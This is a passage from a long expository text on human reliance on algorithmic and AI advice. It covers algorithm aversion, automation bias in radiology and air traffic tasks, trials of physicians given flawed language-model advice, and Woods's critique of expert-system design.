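A further experiment, with 76 students, separated good advice from bad. The computer made up the advice by adding a fixed number of years to the student's answer or subtracting it, so that half the advice pointed towards the true date and half away from it. The more knowledgeable students gave distant advice a weight of 0.27 when it pointed towards the truth and 0.18 when it pointed away. They could evidently tell the difference to some extent, perhaps because a date nearer the truth helped them remember. But they gave near advice that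 pointed towards the truth a weight of 0.33, so distance also reduced the influence of helpful advice, when they had the most to gain from it.

Having more advisers doesn't help as much as it should. *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* (2007) found that people gained substantially from several opinions but lost part of the benefit by favouring their own. According to Yaniv (2012), participants gave the other opinions about the same total weight whether there were two, four or eight of them. Someone who does this would learn much less from several independent machines that agree than she should under Bayes' rule.

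### One visible mistake

Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. The best-known evidence about algorithms comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015).

In their first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and were asked to predict how well real past applicants had done, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. One group first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how they turned out, another saw the model's forecasts and how those turned out, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Then everyone chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants.

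Among participants who saw both sets of practice forecasts, the model was more accurate, with an average error of 23 percentile points compared with 27 for their own forecasts. Choosing the model would have earned participants an average bonus of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for relying on themselves. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.0 in the control group and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

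The effect also appeared when the gap in accuracy was much wider. In an online task about airline traffic, the model made about half as much error as the 1,036 participants. Over all five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, and they still chose it less often than people who had never seen it forecast.

A person who expected a sophisticated model to be nearly perfect has good reason to think less of it after learning that it misses by 23 points, but no good reason to prefer a human forecaster who misses by 27. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster chose the human, so the model had to seem better than the human to be chosen as often.

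These studies measured general readiness to use an algorithm. Participants committed in advance to one forecaster, so they could not accept some of the model's forecasts and reject others. The studies also do not show that people dislike algorithms from the start, since the control group had more confidence in the model (3.0) than in themselves (2.7). Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation: People prefer algorithmic to human judgment*, complain that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as if it were about how often people use algorithms in general, when it is about what happens after people see an algorithm err.

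An operator who works with a machine long enough will see it make mistakes, so it matters whether anything can prevent the resulting loss of trust. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies in which students used an automated aid to help decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. That explanation increased both their trust in the aid and their reliance on it.

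A likely reason is that an unexplained mistake could have many causes, including a broken machine. A student who knows what can fool the aid may see a mistake as a known weakness rather than a general failure. But the explanation is about the aid in general, not any particular slide. It makes people more willing to accept advice, and it helps them tell correct advice from incorrect advice only if they can recognise the slides on which the aid is likely to fail.

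### Results that professionals cannot connect to their own reading

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied decisions with more at stake than students' guesses about dates. They followed 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital for ten months from January 2019 and recorded more than 1,000 diagnoses. Three departments each used a different AI tool. One marked possible nodules on lung scans, another marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and the third estimated the maturity of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand. All three tools used neural networks, had good published results and gave no reasons for their output. In each department, the radiologist formed a judgement before looking at the tool's result, which usually differed from the radiologist's own.

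Only the lung radiologists regularly used the software's results. When it circled a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. In one case, the software marked three spots that the radiologist had not expected. He examined each, added two to his findings and rejected the third. He never learned why the software had marked them, but he could check whether they looked like nodules.

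The breast radiologists had more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. They usually glanced at the tool's marks and dismissed them, because years of false alarms had convinced them that looking harder was a waste of time. They also disregarded the tool when it didn't mark an area that worried them, since they would have to answer for a missed cancer. One explained that nobody could call off a biopsy just because the tool had left an area unmarked.

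The bone-age radiologists had an easier task, but the advice they received was stranger. They compared the X-ray with textbook pictures spaced a year apart, while the software gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", and they had no idea how anyone could be so precise. When they disagreed with the software, they looked at the same X-ray and textbook again, learned nothing new and usually kept their own answer.

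All three tools were equally opaque, so opacity alone cannot explain why only one department used its tool. The lung radiologists could check each mark against a rich set of images, and they knew that they sometimes missed nodules. The breast radiologists had no time to check, and the bone-age radiologists had nothing else to look at, so only the lung radiologists had an equivalent of the blood test in the lupus case.

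Lebovitz and colleagues observed whether radiologists used the results, but could not establish whether the radiologists were right to reject them, because the hospital lacked full information on what later happened to the patients. Many of the dismissed marks may have been false alarms. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back about an area the breast software had not marked, and a colleague who saw the new images judged the area benign. The software may have been right, but that is uncertain without a longer follow-up.

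Lack of time also seems to cause overrides outside medicine. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, studied managers at the fashion chain Zara who received recommended prices for clearance sales. The system was meant to save them work, but most managers were more likely to depart from its prices when they had too many recommendations to check, according to a summary by IESE Business School. Zara later gave managers clearer feedback on the revenue they had achieved, and those who had overridden the system most began to follow it more. The study measured whether managers departed from the recommended price and by how much, which does not establish that the overrides they gave up were bad.

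Advice about treatment adds another difficulty, because the right choice may remain unknown even afterwards. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat real past cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model called the AI Clinician advised them. It sorts patients into 750 states and has 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to choose from. For each state, it recommends the combination that it estimates, from past records, leads to the fewest deaths.

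Explanations made the clinicians more confident in the AI, but did not appear to change how often they agreed with its recommendations. Some clinicians ignored it in every decision, and some accepted at least part of its advice every time. Others accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. The rest negotiated, accepting one part of a recommendation and changing, refusing or postponing another.

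A clinician who accepts the recommended vasopressor but halves the fluid has only partly accepted the advice, so her case fits none of the four outcomes. She has also chosen a different one of the 25 combinations, which the model rated as worse for this patient. She may still be right. Critics of the AI Clinician point out that its recommendations often differ from what bedside clinicians believe, and nobody had tested it on patients under treatment. The study measured agreement because there was no way to measure correctness.

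### Too little weight, or evidence counted twice?

Rejection is harder to see when a radiologist takes a result into account but moves her estimate by the wrong amount than when she dismisses it outright. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023; last revised November 2025) reports an experiment that tested the effects of giving professional radiologists an AI system's predictions and of giving them contextual information that the AI lacked. The contextual information improved their performance, but the AI's predictions made no difference on average.

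Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own information (the correlation neglect described earlier). These mistakes can partly cancel out, but an experiment can separate them.

Bayes' rule has a simple form in odds:

odds after = odds before × L

Here L is the rate at which the machine gives this score to ill patients, divided by the rate at which it gives this score to healthy ones. To allow for overlap, the radiologist has to use the value of L among scans she reads the way she read this one. If she ignores overlap, she uses the value for all scans. If she gives the machine too little weight, she in effect multiplies by L^w, with w below 1.

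Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a disease at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the machine gives a high score. Over all scans, a high score is 8 times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. But the scans she puts at 20% tend to show a faint shadow, and the machine often gives faint shadows a high score even in healthy patients. Among those scans, a high score is only 3 times as common in ill patients (L = 3), so the correct new odds are 3 to 4, or 43%. Suppose the numbers are the same for a second disease, but the machine detects something she doesn't look at. L is then still 8 among the scans she puts at 20%, and the correct probability is 67%. The table sets w at 0.5 for the radiologists who underweight the machine.

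| | Disease with the faint shadow | Second disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 43% | 67% |
| Underweights the machine only | 30% | 41% |
| Ignores overlap only | 67% | 67% |
| Makes both mistakes | 41% | 41% |

A radiologist who both ignores overlap and underweights the machine's advice looks almost perfect on the disease with the faint shadow. On the second disease, her estimate stays below 50% when it should be well above, so she rejects advice that is probably correct. Researchers can detect ignored overlap by checking whether she changes her estimate equally for both diseases, and underweighting by checking whether she changes it too little even where there is no overlap. Both checks require her estimates with and without the machine's advice and a reliable diagnosis for each patient.

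The distinction matters for the remedy. Suppose a hospital persuades the radiologist who makes both mistakes to give the machine its full weight. She will no longer underrely on it for the second disease, and will get that one right. But she will overrely on it for the disease with the faint shadow, where her answer will rise from 41% to 67% when it should be 43%.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either the radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. In a 2025 editorial, co-author Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol similarly called for a clear separation of roles, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

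### An algorithm that people could read

Operators don't always accept more correct advice when the reasoning behind it is plain, so difficulty following the reasoning may not fully explain why they reject it. Air traffic controllers have even rejected their own past solutions when these were presented as a machine's advice.

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a large multinational fashion company, where employees decided how many units of each product to send to each store. Some recommendations came from a model whose workings the employees could follow, and others from one whose workings they could not. The models performed about equally well. When employees felt very uncertain about a decision, they accepted more recommendations from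 the opaque model and achieved better results with it.

The researchers then carried out 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions, and identified what they call overconfident troubleshooting. People who could see how the readable model worked thought they understood the process better than they did, so they overruled the model. Suppose an employee sees that the model bases its figure on the last few weeks of sales, and remembers that it rained during one of them. She raises the order to make up for the rain. With the opaque model, she would have had nothing to correct. In a summary of the work, MIT Sloan describes the opaque model as harder to question.

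This study measured both how often people accepted advice and how well they did. Since the two models were about equally good, the worse results with the readable one suggest that the extra overrides did harm on balance, although some may have been right. These results don't establish that hiding the reasoning helps, because the interviews pointed to another influence, which the researchers call social proofing. Respected colleagues had helped develop and test the algorithm, and employees who were unsure of themselves may have accepted the opaque model's advice because people they trusted had vouched for it.

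The result also seems to conflict with the experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, in which forecasters did better once they knew which features an algorithm used. Perhaps those forecasters learned what to add but had no formula to adjust. The employees at the fashion company could see the formula, and some thought they could improve it.

### When overriding is a skill

Some overrides that look like stubbornness are correct rejections. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) studied workers who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to "screen in" a report for a closer look. An algorithm gives each case a risk score. For a time the system miscalculated some of its inputs, so the workers saw scores that were too high or too low. The researchers therefore had both the score shown for each case and the score that should have been shown, which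 studies of overrides seldom have.

The workers often overruled the system. They screened in around 30% of the cases with the lowest displayed risk. The system marked some high-risk cases as mandatory, meaning that a worker could screen them out only with approval, and workers screened in just 66% of those. They were more likely to overrule the system when its score was badly wrong, so distrust of the algorithm alone may not explain these figures. They screened in more of the cases whose scores were too low, and they were more likely to override a mandatory mark when a correct calculation would not have produced it.

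They could do this because they had heard the call and could look up the family's history themselves. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the correct history was available to them in the data system even when the algorithm used the wrong one. Like the lung radiologists, they could check the algorithm's answer without understanding the algorithm.

The workers corrected much less clearly for scores that were too high than for scores that were too low, except among the cases with the very highest scores. They may have been less willing to dismiss a warning about a child than to add one, much as the breast radiologists would not call off a biopsy because the software had found nothing. The comparison shows only whether workers noticed that the system had miscalculated a score, and a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a particular child.

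## Why wrong advice is accepted

The workers who screened reports of child abuse could correct a miscalculated score because they had heard the call themselves. Other operators could check the evidence but accept the wrong answer anyway. Mosier and Skitka described this tendency in 1996 and called it automation bias, in which a person lets a machine's output replace their own search for evidence (cited in Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*).

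Overreliance on a machine leads to two kinds of error. An operator makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, as when a doctor treats a patient for lupus because the software wrongly suggested it. An error of omission is a failure to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a doctor overlooks a tumour because the software marked nothing. This is also overreliance, since silence from a machine that is supposed to give warnings amounts to advice that nothing needs doing.

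When an AI tool fails to flag a problem, its supervisor can overlook something they would have caught alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a 2026 study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, in which ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. For the 14 cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras recorded only slightly less scrutiny with the tool, at 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. These averages don't show whether readers failed to look at the tumours or looked at them and dismissed them.

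The tool's false alarms did no such harm. On healthy mammograms that the tool had marked, readers gave the all-clear more often with the tool (39%) than without it (21%). The tool marked anything that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a mark could come with a low score, which perhaps reassured readers. On one normal mammogram, the highest score was 35, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six without the tool to two with it.

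Operators accept wrong advice for at least four reasons. They may have no alternative answer. They may be able to check the advice, but checking may not seem worth the time and effort. They may have stopped checking after a long run of correct advice. Or they may suspect that the advice is wrong but face a greater personal risk if they override it than if they comply. Better training might help operators who have no alternative answer, but it would do little for those who comply because they fear blame.

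### No rival answer

The doctor who gave each of four diagnoses a 25% probability had good reason to accept the machine's choice, because she had no reason to prefer another. If people often over-rely on machine advice for this reason, wrong advice should do more harm to those who know less.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested this in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They graded each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. The suggested grade was correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the system a good name, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The radiologists graded these shares of the mammograms correctly:

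| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists did about equally well, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have seen no benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got over half of the cases wrong.

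The table overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions. Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, as Diagnostic Imaging pointed out, so the gap between the columns also includes any benefit from the correct ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the experiment measured responses to purported AI advice, not to a tool in actual use.

Experience protected people much better in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 20 radiology residents assessed 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Each resident saw a correct estimate for some cases and a wrong one for others. Early-stage residents chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a correct estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. For malignant cases, their accuracy fell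 from 92% to 48%. The overall accuracy of residents in their fourth or fifth year, all of whom had completed a rotation in breast imaging, fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%.

These residents were probably misled less than the very experienced radiologists in the earlier study because their task was easier to check. They read written reports that already described the findings, whereas the radiologists had to find and judge the abnormalities in the images. The wrong estimates were also at least 33 percentage points away from the correct ones. A resident who knew what the findings meant would have had a firm answer before reaching the AI's figure. When the estimate was wrong, the advanced residents' median confidence in it was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for the early-stage residents.

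In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiographers and students, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 among the students. Correct feedback raised it by about 13 points in both cases. Since the students lost more from bad advice but gained no more from good advice, the qualified staff seem to have been better at telling the two apart.

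Professionals may also resist wrong advice because they resist advice in general. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares non-experts on an art task with professionals on a dermatology task. Misleading AI advice cut the non-experts' accuracy from 51.2% to 34.0% and the professionals' from 51.0% to 43.9%. When the professionals were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer 15% of the time, compared with 33% for the non-experts. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 10% of the time, compared with 31%. These rates don't suggest that the professionals could tell good advice from bad. The two tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but within the art task, the participants who did best against misleading advice tended to do worst when the advice was correct.

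People may also accept wrong advice when they believe it comes from a human. According to *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Gaube and colleagues found that wrong diagnostic advice lowered physicians' accuracy whether it was labelled "AI" or "radiologist".

### The cost of checking

Manzey and colleagues studied people who could find a rival answer themselves. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something failed, such as a valve or a sensor, the student had to identify the fault and order the right repair. Fourteen students worked alone and 42 had an automated aid. For a third of those 42, the aid only diagnosed the fault. For another third, it also listed what to do, and for the rest, it carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers warned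 all 42 that the aid was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis, which they could do by clicking on the relevant gauges.

The aid diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly and the next one wrongly. Eighteen of the 42 students who used it followed the wrong diagnosis, although 13 of the 14 who worked without it identified the same fault correctly. The share who followed it was 43% with the diagnosis alone, 50% with the list of actions and 36% with automatic repair. These differences were not significant, but groups of 14 are too small to rule out a moderate effect. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which the amount of automation did matter. Pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft followed wrong advice that contradicted what they could feel. Wrong advice harmed their performance more when the aid recommended a response than when it only reported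 where the ice was.

Students checked less when checking took more work. They opened 97.6% of the necessary information when two gauges were enough and 93.1% when they needed three or four. For the hardest faults, they also had to intervene in the system to see how it reacted, and the share fell to 91.1%. Most of that shortfall came from students whose aid did the repairs. They looked at the gauges but tended to skip the interventions.

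The students had a reason not to check, even if it looks like laziness. A student who never checked anything would have got 18 of 19 faults right, or 95%, while those working alone got about 91% right. If all mistakes are equally serious, the only benefit of checking is catching the occasional error, which has to be weighed against the time it takes. In a real space capsule, one wrong repair might do enough harm to outweigh all the time saved.

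Yet incomplete checking explains fewer than half of the errors. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every gauge needed to show that it was wrong. The students who caught the mistake spent longer on each gauge than they had before, as if something had made them pause, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

### A run of correct advice

Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked without taking in what they saw, and ran a second experiment to test this. This time 88 students used the aid that carried out repairs. It gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final, wrong one. Half of the students had also seen it fail once at the start. As soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the gauges had shown.

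| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

The longer run of success did not make errors more common, but never having seen the aid fail did. Of the 44 students who had never seen it fail, 9 followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. Students who had seen an early failure also kept checking more thoroughly, opening 97.4% of the necessary information over the session, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust in the aid recovered slowly as it diagnosed further faults correctly, but they checked as thoroughly as before.

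So a long run of correct advice may be dangerous mainly because it contains no failures. The experiment doesn't settle this, because it gave students only 20 correct diagnoses over a couple of hours, while a long run in a control room takes months or years. However, in the camouflaged-soldier experiments, students who saw an aid err went on to distrust even reliable aids. Manzey and colleagues measured how carefully students checked, which an early failure clearly improved.

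Eleven students followed the aid's final wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened everything they needed to check it. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it had been much lower. Only one student followed the aid knowing that the readings contradicted it, and he couldn't clearly explain why.

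Clicks don't prove supervision. A log of this experiment would show that five students fully checked a diagnosis and then approved it, but not that the check made no difference for four of them.

### How advice works against the other answer

In 2021, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues used a simplified form of air traffic control to study how advice affects a person who is examining the evidence (*Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*). Twenty-four people, none of them recruited as controllers, saw pairs of aircraft on converging paths and had eight seconds to judge whether each pair would pass too close together. Each person made 2,400 decisions, half of them with an aid that was right 90% of the time.

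Without the aid, participants were right 89% of the time on comparable trials. With it, they were right 94% of the time when its advice was correct and 73% when it was wrong. The overall accuracy works out as

0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.73 ≈ 0.92

which is slightly better than either the people or the aid alone. The participants rejected 73% of the wrong advice and only 6% of the correct advice, so they discriminated well. They could do so because the display contained everything they needed for a judgement of their own.

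Strickland and colleagues explained how people combined the two sources using a model in which evidence for each answer builds up separately until one total reaches a threshold, and the person gives that answer. Advice could speed up the build-up of evidence for the answer it recommends or slow it down for the other answer. As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 10 units and two aircraft are on course to conflict. Evidence for "conflict" builds up at 4 units a second and evidence for "no conflict" at 2, so the person correctly answers "conflict" after 2.5 seconds. Now suppose the aid wrongly recommends "no conflict". If this adds 3 units a second to "no conflict", the person gives that wrong answer after only 2 seconds. If it instead subtracts 1.5 units a second from "conflict", the person still answers correctly, but after 4 seconds.

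Participants' response times were consistent with this slowing. When the advice was wrong, their correct answers took 2.48 seconds, compared with 2.02 seconds on matching trials without the aid. When the advice was right, they answered no faster than they did without it. In the fitted model, advice also slightly sped up the answer it recommended, but it slowed the other answer much more, and this slowing accounted for most of the gains and losses in accuracy. People therefore held back from following advice at once. The aid could not easily trigger an answer by itself, because they still had to gather some evidence from the display.

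The same process makes wrong advice harmful to someone who is checking it. Evidence for the right answer builds up against resistance, so random variation in the process leads to the wrong answer more often. Participants who gained more from correct advice also tended to lose more from wrong advice (the correlation was 0.79). They differed mainly in how strongly the aid affected them, so much of the difference was in how readily they accepted its advice. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) again reports gains from correct advice and losses from wrong advice, in a further study of the same task with aids of varying reliability.

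### The personal risk of overriding

Strickland and colleagues gave participants a strong reason to be careful. In the blocks with an aid, each correct answer earned one point, wrongly rejecting the aid's advice lost one, and wrongly accepting it lost nine. Somebody who always followed the aid would have earned nothing. Participants did not know the exact penalties, but they knew that they would lose more points for wrongly accepting advice than for wrongly rejecting it.

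Employers can create the opposite incentive. Let *b* be what an operator personally loses by accepting wrong advice instead of overriding it, and *B* what she loses by overriding correct advice instead of accepting it. If she thinks the advice is wrong with probability q, and there are only two options, it pays her to override when

q > B / (B + b)

If a supervisor would lose as much by overriding good advice as by accepting bad advice, she should override whenever she thinks the advice is more likely wrong than right. But she may lose three times as much from a bad override, because she would have to explain it alone, while she could blame a bad acceptance on the system. She should then override only if she thinks the chance that the advice is wrong is above 75%. If she puts that chance between 50% and 75%, she accepts advice that she believes is wrong. In the aircraft task, participants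 lost 10 points for accepting bad advice and 2 for overriding good advice, so the threshold was 2/12, or 17%. Their accuracy still fell to 73% when the aid was wrong, so the heavier penalty for accepting bad advice did not eliminate overreliance.

The case for this fourth reason rests more on incentives than on experiments. Some air traffic controllers have accepted advice they disagreed with, which is consistent with it, but they might have done so out of modesty. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, list undue diffidence and complacency among the failings of people who supervise reliable machines. Fear of blame also doesn't always lead people to follow the machine, as shown by the breast radiologists who feared having to answer for a missed cancer. Dratsch suggested, according to RSNA, that people who feel accountable for their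 own decisions may show less automation bias. Accountability for the result does give operators a reason to check the machine's advice, but having to justify every departure from that advice gives them a reason to comply.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three airmen on board. *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory report (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), attributes such friendly-fire shootings to misclassified radar tracks. It describes crews using Patriot against ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored it. An operator who does nothing in this mode has in effect accepted the machine's classification, so an error of omission is enough for the system to fire a missile.

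In the Tornado's case, the British military inquiry found that the air-defence crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight towards them. The system had sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them the symbol was wrong.

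Three of the four reasons applied at once. The crew had no good rival answer, since the symbol and the unanswered query both pointed to a missile. Checking further would have taken time they might not have had. If they had held fire against a real missile, it could have killed them. So *b* in the formula is far smaller than *B*, and a crew would fire even if they thought the classification was probably wrong. Hawley and colleagues nonetheless saw no alternative to automation, because modern threats approach too fast for people to handle unaided.

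### Flawed advice from language models

Doctors who consult a language model usually have more than a minute, and they get its advice in prose. A fluent explanation might make a wrong answer more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but says the studies it found had not tested it directly. Randomized trials have measured how much harm flawed advice from such a model does.

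*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol for a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. The physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the model's recommendations unaltered. The other half got recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

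*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice and 73.3% for the group with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physician's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. These averages cover all six cases, three of which contained planted errors. If the errors affected only those three, the differences there were about twice as large. About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, so some may never have seen the errors.

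The control group had good advice, so the trial compares good advice with bad. It doesn't establish that physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. The trial also cannot measure the effect of the course, because everyone had taken it, but it does show that the gap between the groups was large even after 20 hours of instruction. *From model failure to system harm* reports that systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points in an earlier randomized study of 457 clinicians, a loss roughly similar to the one in this trial.

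Warnings have a mixed record. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* reports a randomized trial of ChatGPT's general notice with 186 fourth-year medical students. The students diagnosed three cases and then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. The notice did not make them less likely to switch. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so the trial tested students' readiness to switch more than their ability to spot errors. But the notice is unlikely to help people spot errors either, because it is the same for every answer.

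A warning that differed from case to case did help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, derived from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, but only the traffic light could help a physician identify which recommendations to doubt. The traffic light will fail when the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

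Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than a model's own. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied errors the model made itself. Each of 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions, saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

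Physicians adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own 64.6% of the time when the reverse was true, so they distinguished good advice from bad fairly well. When they gave up a correct answer, they nearly always thought that a source supported the model. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one source supported it. The study did not assign supporting sources at random, so some physicians may have judged a source more generously because the answer had already persuaded them. Either way, these physicians had read the evidence before they accepted the wrong answer.

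## Is the person at fault, or the way the advice is presented?

A hospital that wants its physicians to accept fewer wrong answers from a program can select and train them differently, or it can change what the program shows them. Its choice depends on where it thinks the fault lies.

There is a good case for blaming the person. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones, and students who had once seen the space-capsule aid fail checked it more thoroughly afterwards. Everyone used the same equipment, so the difference came from their knowledge or experience. On this view, an employer should select supervisors who know the task, let them practise on the machine's failures and hold them accountable for their decisions. This is practical, because most employers buy a finished program that they can't redesign.

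Some makers of early expert systems took a similar view of doctors who ignored their products. According to Woods's 1985 article *Cognitive Technologies*, they treated the quality of a program's answers and doctors' willingness to accept them as separate matters, so they looked for remedies that left the program's reasoning unchanged. One was to put useful office functions, such as data-entry forms and standard reports, on the same computer. Another was to let doctors enter facts they considered important, even if the program did not use them. Woods thought the doctors' reluctance was very often a symptom of a poor fit between the person and the program.

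### An answer to take or leave

Woods examined an imaginary consultation with an expert system. The user starts the session, and the program selects the data it needs and prompts the user for them. It then presents a solution, perhaps with a justification, which the user accepts or overrides. The designer has automated the thinking and left the user to fetch data for the machine and filter out its bad answers.

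The user is still responsible for the outcome and has the authority, in principle, to overrule the machine. Woods doubted that she has it in practice, because she can only accept or reject an answer that she played little part in reaching. He saw a danger that some users in this double bind of responsibility without authority would always reject the machine's answers, perhaps by finding or inventing reasons to call it unreliable. Others would leave the decisions to the machine, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them.

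If an operator would lose far more by overruling a correct machine than by obeying a wrong one, then by the earlier formula for the personal risk of overriding, she has reason to override only when she is nearly certain the machine is wrong. She will seldom be that sure about an answer she can't check, so she will nearly always comply, even though her job description gives her the final say.

Doctors who consult a human specialist usually avoid this problem. According to Woods, people who refer a problem to a specialist generally hand over both the authority and the responsibility for solving it. But a person's advice can fail in the same way as a machine's. Woods cites studies by Alty and Coombs of people seeking help from human advisers. In the unsatisfactory encounters, the adviser kept control, asking for specific facts, thinking the matter over and announcing a solution with little explanation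 of how he had reached it.

Woods wanted designers to start with what people do badly in a particular job. People who settle on one explanation too early, for example, need help considering others, and a machine that gives its own answer might make them settle even sooner. He also wanted designers to judge a system by how well the person and machine perform together. A program that is usually right can fail that test if its user can't tell when it is wrong.

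Woods reasoned mostly about a hypothetical system and left readers to judge how many real systems resembled it. The intensive-care clinicians who worked through past sepsis cases fit his description only partly, because some of them accepted one part of a recommendation and changed the rest. The double bind is therefore a risk that operators can sometimes escape, especially when they can alter the advice. A fair test of his position has to give similar people the same problem and change only the design.

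### Thirty pilots and three versions of a flight planner

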